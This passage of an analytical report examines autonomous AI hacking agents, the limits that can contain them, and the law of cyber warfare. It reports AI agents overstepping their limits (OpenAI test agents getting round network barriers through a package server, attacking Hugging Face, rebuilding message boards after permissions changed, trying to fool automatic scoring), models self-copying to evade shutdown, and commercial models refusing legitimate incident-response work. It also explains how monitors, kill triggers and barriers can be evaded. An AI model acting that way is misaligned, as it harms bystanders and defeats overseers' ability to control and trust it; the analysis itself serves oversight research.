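War raises *A*, the harm an attack would do, which is a reason to lower the threshold and let an agent act on weaker evidence. But war can also raise *W*, the harm of acting wrongly, because people may die if an agent wrongly cuts off a network that soldiers are using.

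Dotterrer and colleagues add that people under stress make mistakes that agents may not, and cite research suggesting that AI can operate in the spirit of the laws of war without a human in the loop. Arkin made the same argument about robots. It is most persuasive when the human is a tired defender in the middle of an attack, who may approve any recommended action anyway.

The argument that human approval takes too long is weaker for attack than for defence. A defender has to respond when the enemy strikes, but an attacker usually chooses the moment. Conti's members spent eight weeks inside the Irish health service's network, long enough for an officer to have approved a great many actions. The better argument for autonomous attack is that operators can't communicate with their software inside some targets' networks. Commanders who accept this argument give up control to gain access rather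 than speed, and no incoming attack forces them to do so.

Supporters also point to rivals who may hold back less. Dubber and Lazar (2025) note in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have confirmed that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units use language models in their work, for example to process stolen mailboxes. In mid-2025, they knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group later that year, people still made the main decisions. This is good evidence that rivals use AI, but it only weakly supports the claim that they have stopped requiring their officers' approval.

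### Losing control of the copies

Dubber and Lazar think states will build such agents regardless, and that the most serious danger is losing control of one. An armed robot that goes wrong runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software needs neither and can copy itself. Once an agent has spread copies across many networks, or divided itself among machines that can replace each other, switching off one copy or machine achieves little.

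Suppose an agent has 1,000 copies and defenders have a 99 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. They would miss ten on average, and their chance of finding all 1,000 would be about one in 23,000. If a single surviving copy can spread again, the defenders have to start over.

On this account, losing control of military agents would be especially dangerous because of how states would use them. Governments already threaten each other's electricity, water and fuel supplies, so they would probably design the agents to attack those. A small state might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government or cut it off from the internet. An officer who approved such a system would have to make the ethical judgement before the war began. Fear of falling behind would also push states to deploy agents before testing them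 properly.

Dubber and Lazar answer several objections, including that autonomous agents are too brittle to survive alone. They reply that software can read network traffic far more easily than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. This objection is also weaker now. In 2025, agents still lacked a module that could reliably plan a whole operation, but models have since completed the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network without help.

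Another objection is that a large model can't copy itself unnoticed. People who think it could reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of big companies without prompt detection, and that an agent could put its full model only on idle, powerful machines and leave tiny loaders elsewhere. This is the least certain part of their case. They concede that running a model in pieces across a poor connection is slow and hard to coordinate. The most capable open-weight models have trillions of parameters and won't fit on a laptop, so a copy could run on fewer machines than it could hide on. An agent that called a company's model over the internet would stop working when the company closed the account.

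They also doubt that a ban would work, since states can't verify one without disclosing the flaws they have found, and stolen code spreads more easily than uranium. Instead they want governments to keep such agents away from proxy groups, research ways to disable the agents, and make sure people can run power and water systems by hand.

ECHOTRIBBLE's slides describe software that copies itself, the feature that worries Dubber and Lazar most. The plan for the agents to destroy themselves after the mission partly addresses this concern. It works if every copy detects that the mission is over, including any on a disconnected machine, and if none has spread to a device unknown to the officer who approved the mission.

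## Limits built into models, tools and access

An officer who has approved a mission needs a way to keep the agent within its scope after she stops watching. Engineers can limit what the agent can reach and do, and companies can limit who can use a powerful model. These limits work even if the agent has no conscience and nobody approves each step, but someone must be willing and able to impose them.

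### Where an agent can go

The simplest limit is a list of permitted targets. When the agent tries to open a connection, software outside the model checks the address against the list and drops the connection if the address isn't there, whatever the agent's reasoning. Even if Claude Mythos 5 had still concluded that it was in a simulation, such a list would have kept it from reaching a real company's database. Only telling the model about a limit is much weaker. In Anthropic's exercises, the model was told in its instructions that there was no internet access, but nothing enforced this.

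OpenAI did enforce its limit, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got round it through the server that supplied their software packages. OpenAI had set up that server partly to keep agents from contacting public software sites directly. The agents exploited flaws in the server to make it send their requests. An agent that takes control of a machine on a list of permitted targets can therefore reach whatever that machine can, even targets that aren't on the list.

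OpenAI is now restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations at two levels, around each sandbox and around the whole cluster of machines. It is also trying to prevent agents from altering either barrier. Two barriers help a great deal if they fail independently. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of getting through each one. It then gets through both 1 percent of the time. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that it finds a shared server that bypasses both, its chance of escape is

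0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

or about 6 percent. A third barrier with the same gap would only reduce this to 5.1 percent, so finding the shared server is worth more than building another wall.

The list also can't protect bystanders who share a machine with the target, such as the clinic's patients when their records are on the ministry's server. And it may stop working over time. Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker whose safeguards reliably keep an agent within its scope until a user swaps in a stronger model, which gets past them. The earlier tests of those safeguards are then of little use, even though the tool itself hasn't changed.

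### What an agent can do there

Engineers can also give an agent only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's agents needed to download software, but their shared login let them leave files on the package server too. They used that access to build the first message board, without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI stopped giving new agents the shared login in early July, and within days agents were writing messages in the names of folders instead.

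Ordinary bugs can also cause permissions to fail. In February 2026, Microsoft confirmed that its Copilot assistant had been summarising confidential emails for weeks, although customers had set labels to prevent it. *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), attributes this to a coding error rather than to malice or cunning by the model.

Permissions are a particular problem for an agent whose job is hacking. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite Simon Willison's warning about a "lethal trifecta" of abilities, which are reading private information, taking in material from outsiders and sending messages out. An agent with all three may obey an instruction hidden in a web page or an email and send the private information away. A company can protect an office assistant by removing one of these abilities, but a spy agency's agent needs all three to steal a ministry's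 email, and the ministry could plant instructions for it to find. Happe and colleagues give the example of a website whose hidden text tells a scanning agent to attack another site. The list of permitted targets would stop that attack even if the agent had been fooled.

The harness can also block actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting files or shutting down equipment, until someone authorises them. This limit acts just before the damage would happen, so it is useful when an agent has mistaken a hospital's booking system for a test machine. It is hard to write because the same action can matter more in one place than another. Restarting a computer is trivial in an office but may not be on a hospital ward. Copying a medical record can't be undone either, but a block on copying would stop an AI agent used for spying from working. An agent that writes its own programs may also delete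 a file in a way the block doesn't recognise. An organisation can make more actions reversible on its own network by taking a backup before each change, but an attacker on somebody else's network usually can't.

If the agent can't edit them, logs let people find out what happened, repair the damage and decide who was at fault, though they don't stop harm as it occurs. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, though they did try to fool the automatic scoring. Investigators could therefore reconstruct much of the attack. A spy agency has reasons both to keep and to avoid complete logs of an operation, since they are also evidence against the agency.

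### Stopping an agent

Stopping an agent reliably requires a way to reach it, someone ready to send the stop command, and an agent that can't block the command. OpenAI is building tools that can halt all tests of one kind at once. That works in OpenAI's own data centre, but it is much harder on an enemy's network, where an agent may have no contact with its operator and avoiding shutdown is part of its task.

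In March 2026, policy researchers proposed two safeguards for agents that could run whole campaigns on their own for weeks or months. The first is a hidden trigger, known only to the operator, that would disable the agent wherever it was. The operator would have to send the trigger anonymously and keep any description of it out of the agent's training data, or the agent might learn to disable the trigger. The second is a simpler agent that travels with the main one, watches it for tampering or strange behaviour, and destroys it if necessary. This monitor would run on a separate model with greater privileges and share no memory with the main agent, so an attacker would have to corrupt both.

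The researchers want the monitor to destroy the agent in uncertain cases, and accept that some missions would fail. A defender who worked out what triggered the monitor could make it destroy the agent. A military customer might consider this a defect, though a hospital on the same network might welcome it. The researchers concede that many of these ideas are untested, and that technical safeguards alone will probably not contain a system built to overcome security. They conclude that an operator who can't meet the necessary standards has no justification for high-risk use.

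### Monitoring by the company that supplies the model

When an agent runs on a company's computers, the company can monitor it with filters that examine requests and answers, and with systems that look for suspicious patterns across an account. The operator can't easily switch these off, so they are more useful against a malicious operator than any safeguard in the operator's own harness.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI checked whether the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught it. Its filters would have flagged the dangerous answers in the ExploitGym test as unsafe. But ExploitGym asks for working attacks, so the filters would have prevented the break-in by preventing the test. OpenAI had switched them off for that reason.

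Two other checks are better at distinguishing the exercise from a crime. In one, a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions and either blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. The other monitors the reasoning that agents write as they work. OpenAI says the version it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI tested both checks itself, already knowing what the agents had done.

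Staff also have to act on alerts. In June, they followed up on one but left the test running. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity, so the default when staff are unsure is now to stop the agents rather than let them continue. The agents took almost 13 hours to go from part of one Hugging Face machine to wide control, so a pause within an hour would have been soon enough.

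The same monitoring is less effective against a faster attack. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance each day of noticing a malicious campaign. A campaign that takes 30 days has a 4 percent chance of escaping notice (0.9³⁰), but one that takes five days has a 59 percent chance. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that AI compressed months of skilled work into a few days in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

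Even a slow campaign can succeed. An article in Just Security describes an operation that began in December 2025, the month after that disclosure. The attackers used Claude against several Mexican government agencies for a month and took large amounts of data.

### Deciding who may use a model

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests based on their content. A company can also restrict access based on who the customer is, which helps when a security tester and a thief would type the same request. Most large cloud companies check little more than whether a customer can pay. Happe and colleagues generally favour open-weight models, but they recommend that developers keep models with offensive skills closed and thoroughly check users' identities. OpenAI already limits access to its models that refuse fewer requests to vetted users.

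Identity checks stop casual criminals more easily than determined ones. Happe and colleagues note that state-backed groups have used AI to apply for jobs under false pretences in order to infiltrate companies. People who can pass a job interview can probably pass a customer check. Criminals can also steal a vetted user's account. Strict checks can also exclude legitimate users, since a small town's only computer technician may look less trustworthy on paper than a spy's front company.

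Developers sometimes stagger the release of their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. It gave the model to organisations that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. In June it added 150 organisations in 15 countries. The scheme aims to let defenders repair the flaws before attackers have equally capable tools.

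There is some evidence that giving defenders a head start works. According to Happe and colleagues, Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, and it credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the fixes in one release. But the head start is short, since the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in hacking tests within six months. The fixes protect people who update their browser within those months, but they do less for a hospital that runs old software and waits for a contractor to install patches.

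Governments can override a developer's decisions about who can use a model. Happe and colleagues report that the White House opposed Anthropic's wish to give more companies access to Mythos. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, the US government ordered Anthropic in June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, which in practice disabled both models for everybody. Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

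If all these limits fail, the company can close the account, as Anthropic did in 2025. The attacker then has to open a new account or find another supplier. Losing one account might have had little effect on the operator of exploit_agent, who had several models to choose from.

### The work that commercial models refused

The same restrictions can obstruct a victim's investigation. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff investigating the break-in wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events, and first tried leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, so the providers' safeguards, which Hugging Face says "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) names the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging Face as saying that they "refused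 a large part of that work".

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. The work took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face, the victim, encountered filters that the attacking agents didn't have. It didn't know the agents lacked them when it published its account. It added that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before an attack.

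That is good advice for a company with powerful servers and AI specialists, but a hospital would find it harder to follow. Vetted access could help the hospital only if it had applied beforehand, and an organisation that has never suffered a serious attack may not see the need to apply.

### Who can leave the limits out

Whoever builds an agent controls its target list, permissions, logs and shutdown mechanism. A criminal or a government can leave all of these out. If the agent depends on a closed model, the provider's limits still apply. An open-weight model removes those limits too, because the developer has no account to close and can't monitor use or recall downloaded copies.

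The remaining limit is mostly hardware. The best open-weight models are so large that most people have to rent computers to run them. Csernatoni and Pawlak therefore want governments to focus more on the companies that rent out computing power, host servers and process payments, since these companies could cut off a hostile operator even when no AI company can. Happe and colleagues cite recent research in which small models achieved competitive results in penetration testing, so this limit may weaken. It also barely constrains a state with its own data centres.

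A state might still prefer the strongest closed models, which would give their suppliers some influence over how it used them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested the extent of that influence.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for spying on Americans en masse. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later an official ordered its removal within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over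 Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

Csernatoni and Pawlak value the contract at stake at $200 million and note that OpenAI won a military contract within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Notice & Comment, a blog about regulation, points out that the Pentagon invoked a seldom-used supply chain law when it could have let its relationship with Anthropic wind down through ordinary procurement.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In California, a judge blocked a parallel and much broader ban in March. It ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and forbade defence contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". The court found the ban to be unconstitutional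 retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's determination by two votes to one on 25 September, ruling that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Krumins (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The exclusion stands in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

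The government's best argument concerns power more than the merits of the two prohibitions. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Two of the three judges seemed to share these concerns at a hearing in May. One called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

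This reasoning would count against any restriction a supplier could enforce. A promise in a contract is easy to ignore inside a classified network. A technical limit that the customer can't remove would be a better restraint, but it would also be a clearer example of the power the government objects to. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes other companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

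Anthropic kept its own model out of uses it objected to, at considerable cost, but it couldn't prevent those uses because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Project Raven similarly lost the people who objected and carried on without them. The Anthropic dispute is only an indirect test for cyber operations, because neither of the two prohibitions mentioned them. Even if Anthropic won in every court, that might not limit a programme such as ECHOTRIBBLE.

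### Proposals from 2026

The policy researchers who suggested hidden triggers and monitoring agents in March also proposed four layers of measures for everybody else. They say developers should delay the spread of dangerous models by protecting them from theft. Governments should help weak targets such as water companies and hospitals find and repair flaws. Defenders should set up decoy systems, since early evidence suggests that AI attackers are especially likely to fall for them. Cloud companies should prepare to disrupt an attack in stages, from suspending a login to cutting the power to a group of machines.

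Where states use such agents themselves, the researchers want a president or minister to authorise high-risk operations after a written risk assessment, and legislators to oversee the programme. If an agent is sent to destroy physical equipment, they want someone to be able to intervene at any moment, which would rule out sending it to a disconnected network. They also want agencies to protect staff who report an agent's strange behaviour or an unsafe order. This would preserve a little of what an organisation loses when it replaces people like Lori Stroud with agents, although only staff who still see the operation can report it. The researchers think a complete ban would fail because even responsible states have reasons to want these agents.

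Csernatoni and Pawlak focus on the European Union and on agents already in use. European rules mainly require testing before a product goes on sale. That suits software that does the same thing every time, but an agent's behaviour changes with the tools it has and the material it reads. Csernatoni and Pawlak therefore want organisations that use agents to restrict what the agents can access, monitor and record their actions, report serious failures, and suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. High-risk uses would need political approval and a documented risk assessment. They also want Europe to rely less on American companies' safeguards, which the US government may press the companies to relax.

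The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Requirements built on it would apply to a bank's defensive agent but not to a spy agency's offensive one. Both sets of proposals depend on governments to restrain themselves, except for measures that strengthen the target, such as repairing software, separating networks and training staff to run a water plant by hand, which don't require the attacker's cooperation.

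The table compares the safeguards in four cases. In an accident, a well-meaning user's agent makes a mistake. In a case of misalignment, the agent pursues its task by means its user doesn't want. In the other two cases, a criminal or a state intends the harm and controls its own harness.

| Safeguard | Accident | Misaligned agent | Criminal user | State user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets, enforced outside the model | Strong if the list is right | Strong until the agent finds a way round | None, because he writes the list | Only if the state wants it |
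| Minimal permissions | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage unless the agent gains more | None | Only if the state wants them |
| Blocks on irreversible actions | Good for obvious cases | Weak if the agent finds another method | None | Only if the state wants them |
| Logs | Help with repair | Reveal the behaviour, often too late | Help if the provider or victim keeps them | Help if independent overseers can read them |
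| A reliable stop | Good if someone notices | Good if the agent is connected and can't disable it | None, unless the provider or host cuts him off | Weak on a disconnected network |
| Provider monitoring | Some help | Good if an alert halts the agent | Useful with closed models, none with open-weight ones | Weak, because the state can run its own models |
| Identity checks and vetted access | None | None | Stop casual criminals | Weak |
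| Staged release | None | Gives targets time to repair flaws | Delays him by months | Weak, and the state may get early access |
| Account bans | None | Cut off an agent that uses the account | Delay him until he finds another supplier | Weak |
| A supplier's contract terms | Little | None | None | Weak while other suppliers are willing |
| The target's own defences | Some help | Some help | Good against unskilled attackers | Some help, less against patient ones |

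## International law and responsibility for harm

A state can build its own AI agent without any technical limits and replace a supplier whose contract is too restrictive, but it can't avoid international law as easily. However, the law restrains only the operations it applies to, and it is a weak deterrent if nobody is held responsible for breaches.

### Which rules apply

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous cyber capabilities, meaning software that carries out cyber tasks without real-time human control, so the binding rules are older and more general. Haataja (2024) notes in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* that states agreed in UN talks in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that international law applies to their actions in cyberspace. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's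 approval. Customary law, which binds states because they have long treated it as law, forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other has the right to decide for itself, such as an election.

The law of armed conflict is more detailed and governs individual attacks, but it applies only to wars between states and to sustained fighting involving organised armed groups. It covers cyber operations that form part of such a conflict. It is less clear whether a cyber operation can start an armed conflict by itself. Experts disagree about whether Stuxnet did so, even though it damaged equipment in another country.

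This law therefore did not govern the attack on Ireland's health service, the spying on Thailand's finance ministry or the break-in at Hugging Face. NotPetya is a harder case, because Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict. When one state enters another's networks in peacetime, lawyers mostly ask whether the effects were serious enough to break one of the general rules. Wrecking a power station may count as force, but only copying email almost certainly doesn't, and international law has no general ban on spying. Many states think interfering with another country's computers can violate its sovereignty even without force, but Britain doesn't accept this as a separate rule. An intelligence service that copied a clinic's records along with a ministry's email might break no clear international rule, though it would break the other country's criminal law.

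Gangs are also subject to criminal law. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its members to make hacking a crime and to help each other investigate it, but Russia, where many ransomware gangs operate, never joined. In 2015, states endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging each other's critical infrastructure.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

In an armed conflict, an attacker has three main duties. Distinction means attacking only military targets. An object such as a bridge or a computer is a military target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and disabling it would give the attacker a definite advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check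 the target, to choose methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.

The law judges an attacker by what a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available, not by how much harm the attack turned out to cause.

These duties apply in full only to an "attack", which the law defines as an act of violence, and shutting down a server without physically damaging it may not qualify. The ICRC thinks disabling a computer can be an attack, while some states require physical damage. Under the narrower view, commanders have considerably fewer duties to civilians, although a general duty of constant care towards civilians still applies to every military operation.

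### A port that supplies a hospital

Suppose two states are at war, and one has an AI agent inside the network of the other's largest port. A server there schedules ammunition shipments and deliveries to a hospital, including a drug that 40 patients need every day. The agent may disable the server if doing so would be lawful.

The server is probably a military target as long as it schedules the ammunition, even though civilians use it too. The harder question is proportionality. The hospital has enough of the drug for three days. The agent expects the port to repair the server in two days, but sees a 10 percent chance that repairs will take more than three. If the drug runs out, about 5 percent of the patients will die before the hospital finds another supply. The expected number of deaths is

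0.1 × 40 × 0.05 = 0.2.

The law has no formula that says whether 0.2 expected deaths is excessive for a two-day delay in delivering ammunition. Somebody has to judge that. Most of the other questions are about facts:

| Question | Kind of question | Could an officer settle it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the server schedule military cargo? | Factual | Only provisionally, because its use can change |
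| Would a two-day delay help the attacker? | Factual, with some military judgement | Yes, while the battle plan stays the same |
| How long would repairs take, and how long would the drug last? | Factual | No, the agent needs current information |
| How many deaths would be excessive for this advantage? | Value judgement | Yes, for situations she foresees |
| Could a gentler method cause the same delay? | Factual | Partly, by listing methods to try first |
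| How much risk to the mission should she accept to spare patients? | Value judgement | Yes, roughly |

The officer can therefore settle a good deal beforehand. She might allow up to 0.5 expected deaths if the delay would last at least two days and her side's offensive had not yet begun. She could also tell the agent to start by altering only the ammunition schedule, or to wait until the hospital has just received a delivery. If the agent learned that the hospital had taken in another 80 patients, it would raise its estimate to 0.6 and stop, without anyone having to make a new moral decision.

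The rule fails if the situation changes in a way the officer didn't provide for. If her side cancels the offensive, delaying the ammunition may be worth very little, and even 0.2 expected deaths could be excessive. News of the cancellation wouldn't reach an agent on a disconnected network. She could reduce this risk with an expiry date, as the makers of Stuxnet did with their malware, which stopped working on 24 June 2012.

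Schuller, in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, argues that AI weapons will need goals that people can express in numbers. He contrasts "do not kill more than five civilians", which a machine could apply if it could recognise civilians, with "do the right thing". He thinks an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines could meet the legal standards fairly easily because its surroundings are simple. A port's network is much more complex. A fixed limit on deaths is the wrong legal test, because the acceptable number depends on the military advantage. Schuller acknowledges that people have never agreed on what counts as excessive. Until now they mostly haven't had to, because armies left the decision to commanders and seldom questioned it afterwards. But an officer who writes the number into an agent's orders leaves a record that a court could read.

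In this example, though, the repair-time estimate could easily matter more than her moral judgement. Ireland's health service took months to recover. If the chance of a long outage at the port is really 50 percent, the expected deaths rise to 1.0, twice her limit. An agent that underestimates repair times could follow a careful rule exactly and still launch an attack she would have forbidden.

### How much the orders leave open

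The officer can weigh the harm to the hospital because she knows which server the agent will attack. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, distinguish five levels of detail in a person's instructions. For the port, they would look something like this:

1. Disable this server, using this flaw and these steps.
2. Disable this server, using this type of attack.
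3. Disable this server.
4. Disrupt ammunition shipments at this port.
5. Disrupt the enemy's supply of ammunition.

At the third level, the officer can find out who else depends on the server. At the fifth level, the agent might choose a railway or a different port, and the officer would have to decide what harm to people she had never considered was acceptable. Requiring her to approve each action would help, but it wouldn't make her original order more specific.

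Saito and colleagues devised the levels for a different problem, which is that many civilians now join in hostilities by computer. About 300,000 people subscribed to the online channel of the "IT Army of Ukraine" within weeks of its creation in 2022. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. According to ICRC guidance, a civilian takes a direct part if their act causes the harm in one step, or if it is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation.

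A volunteer who launches an agent and walks away doesn't seem to count as taking part in hostilities, because the agent makes the important decisions later. The law would then treat him like someone who designs weapons in a laboratory. The enemy could prosecute him if it caught him, but it couldn't lawfully target him. Saito and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of the rule. Someone who plants a mine does count as taking part, but they argue that his case is different because he has already decided what will set it off.

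The problem may be smaller than they suggest. In their example, a volunteer tells the agent to attack the network of a particular military supplier. They place this at the fifth level, but it looks more like the fourth, which they think existing law can still handle. They propose that companies hosting agents log how specific each user's instructions were, but they admit this wouldn't cover a volunteer who runs the software at home.

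### Tools or something new

Haataja considers autonomous cyber capabilities to be tools that raise no new legal issues. On this view, autonomy is a form of control that people exercise in advance. The effect on the other state matters most, so a government could not excuse an attack on a hospital by saying that its agent chose the target. Intention matters more under some rules. For example, the ban on coercing other states may not cover an agent that accidentally disrupts an election.

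Other lawyers take the stricter view that these capabilities are unlikely to comply with the law in complex settings unless a person controls them in real time, as closely as the context requires. An attack on an isolated military machine might need no supervision once a commander had checked the target. An attack on a network that soldiers and civilians share would need close supervision, especially if the software can learn or copy itself. These lawyers also argue that AI understands context poorly, though this argument has weakened as models have improved.

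The two views differ less than they appear to. Haataja accepts that autonomy makes a breach more likely, particularly when the software uses AI, and the stricter lawyers mostly want states to apply existing rules more carefully. They disagree about how much designers can control an operation in advance. Haataja thinks designers can make offensive operations lawful because they generally know the effects beforehand. This was broadly true of Stuxnet, but it is less convincing for an agent that chooses its own methods. OpenAI had set its agents the goal of passing a test, which gave little indication that they would attack Hugging Face.

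Both sides worry about software that automatically strikes back at an attacker. Suppose an attack on a military network appears to come from a hospital computer in a neutral country. Within moments, the software would have to work out whether that computer was only a relay, who was behind the attack, and whether the attack was serious enough to justify force in self-defence. The stricter view requires continuous human control here, but states want such software largely because people are too slow. If both points are right, a state should limit the automatic response to its own network, where a temporary block raises few international legal questions, and leave any counterattack to people.

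### Weapons reviews and Directive 3000.09

Before using a new weapon, states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether international law would forbid it in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined, but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A cyber tool needs this review if its users intend it for attacks in the legal sense, so a tool that only copies email probably wouldn't need one. Few states have said publicly that they review cyber tools.

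Reviewers consider a weapon's normal and expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse. This is manageable for a missile, but for an AI agent they also need to know how predictable the agent is, what limits its harness imposes and how it behaves around civilian systems. They can learn much of this only by testing.

Testing gives limited assurance that an agent will follow the rules. An agent that breaks them in 1 percent of its runs has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent tests without a violation (0.99³⁰⁰). If the army then used that agent 1,000 times, it should expect about ten violations. These figures assume that the tests resemble real operations and that the agent doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. A change to the model could also make earlier results worthless, so an army that updates its agent every month would need something closer to continuous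 review.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 sets extra rules for autonomous weapons. Commanders must be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use. The original 2012 version left out cyber systems. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) find it odd that discussions of autonomy have stayed so separate from discussions of cyber operations. They argue that cyber tools tend towards autonomy anyway, because programmers write them in advance to carry out particular tasks.

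The department kept the exclusion when it revised the directive in January 2023, and Haataja still described it as US policy in 2024. Unless the department has changed it since, the Army can field the agents it plans under ECHOTRIBBLE without the senior approval that an armed drone with similar autonomy might need. Their use would still have to comply with the law of armed conflict. Because the directive is an internal policy, the department could extend it to cyber operations without a new treaty or an act of Congress.

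### The responsibility gap

In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmers might have warned the army that the weapon could make mistakes. The commander ordered the mission, but if the weapon really chose its own targets, he couldn't have predicted or controlled its choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to blame a responsibility gap. Sparrow thought that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

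International law partly fills the gap by holding states responsible. If the agent at the port wrongly shut down the hospital's own systems, the state that sent it would owe reparations, whether or not any individual was at fault. This could help the patients if they can prove who sent the agent, but states can easily deny cyber operations, and few governments pay voluntarily.

Command responsibility makes an individual military commander guilty if he knew, or should have known, that forces under his control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop or punish those crimes. This would fit a commander who ignored reports that his AI agents were leaving their assigned networks. But the doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and an AI agent can't commit one because it is not a legal person. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander with launching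 an unlawful attack himself. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though, so a commander who was merely careless might not be convicted.

Another reply is the principle that whoever delegates a task is responsible for its foreseeable results, which Happe and colleagues apply to hacking agents. This principle assumes that nobody has built a backdoor into the model or hidden malicious instructions in the tool. It works well for JadePuffer's operator, but less well for an honest tester whose agent does something nobody expected, which is the case Sparrow had in mind.

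When many people together cause harm through acts that are harmless in themselves, the philosopher Luciano Floridi would by default hold each of them responsible for all of it, whatever they intended, though any of them may be able to show why they shouldn't be. Courts sometimes treat compensation in a similar way. Suppose three companies jointly cause $900,000 of damage and one goes bankrupt. If the victim can claim only a third from each company, they get $600,000. If they can claim the full amount from any of the companies, they still get $900,000.

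### When the model changes after release

The hacking tool that Happe and colleagues imagine, whose safeguards fail once a stronger model replaces the original, is a hard case for all of these replies. Suppose nobody could have predicted the failure when the toolmaker built the tool, and the agent leaves the client's network during a security test and shuts down a pharmacy.

If the user changed the model, it is sensible to hold him responsible under the principle about delegation. He knew he had changed the most important part of the tool and could have tested it again before using it on a client.

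If a supplier upgrades its model without telling the user of a tool built on it, the user may think he is running the same tool as the week before. The toolmaker hasn't changed its product, and the supplier may not know that the tool exists. If the tool then causes harm, each has a fairly good excuse, although all three contributed. This responsibility gap arises because no single person knew enough to foresee the result, and it doesn't depend on the machine having a will of its own.

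In an army, command responsibility would at least identify someone with authority over the whole system who could order new tests after every update, but nobody has that authority over a commercial tool. Floridi's approach ensures that the pharmacy can seek redress from somebody, and it gives all three parties a reason to share information. Happe and colleagues object that blaming the toolmaker would judge its past decisions by what people learned only later. They accept that the toolmaker helped to cause the harm but think this is weak grounds for blame. It seems reasonable to use Floridi's approach to decide who must repair the damage and a stricter test of fault to decide who deserves punishment.

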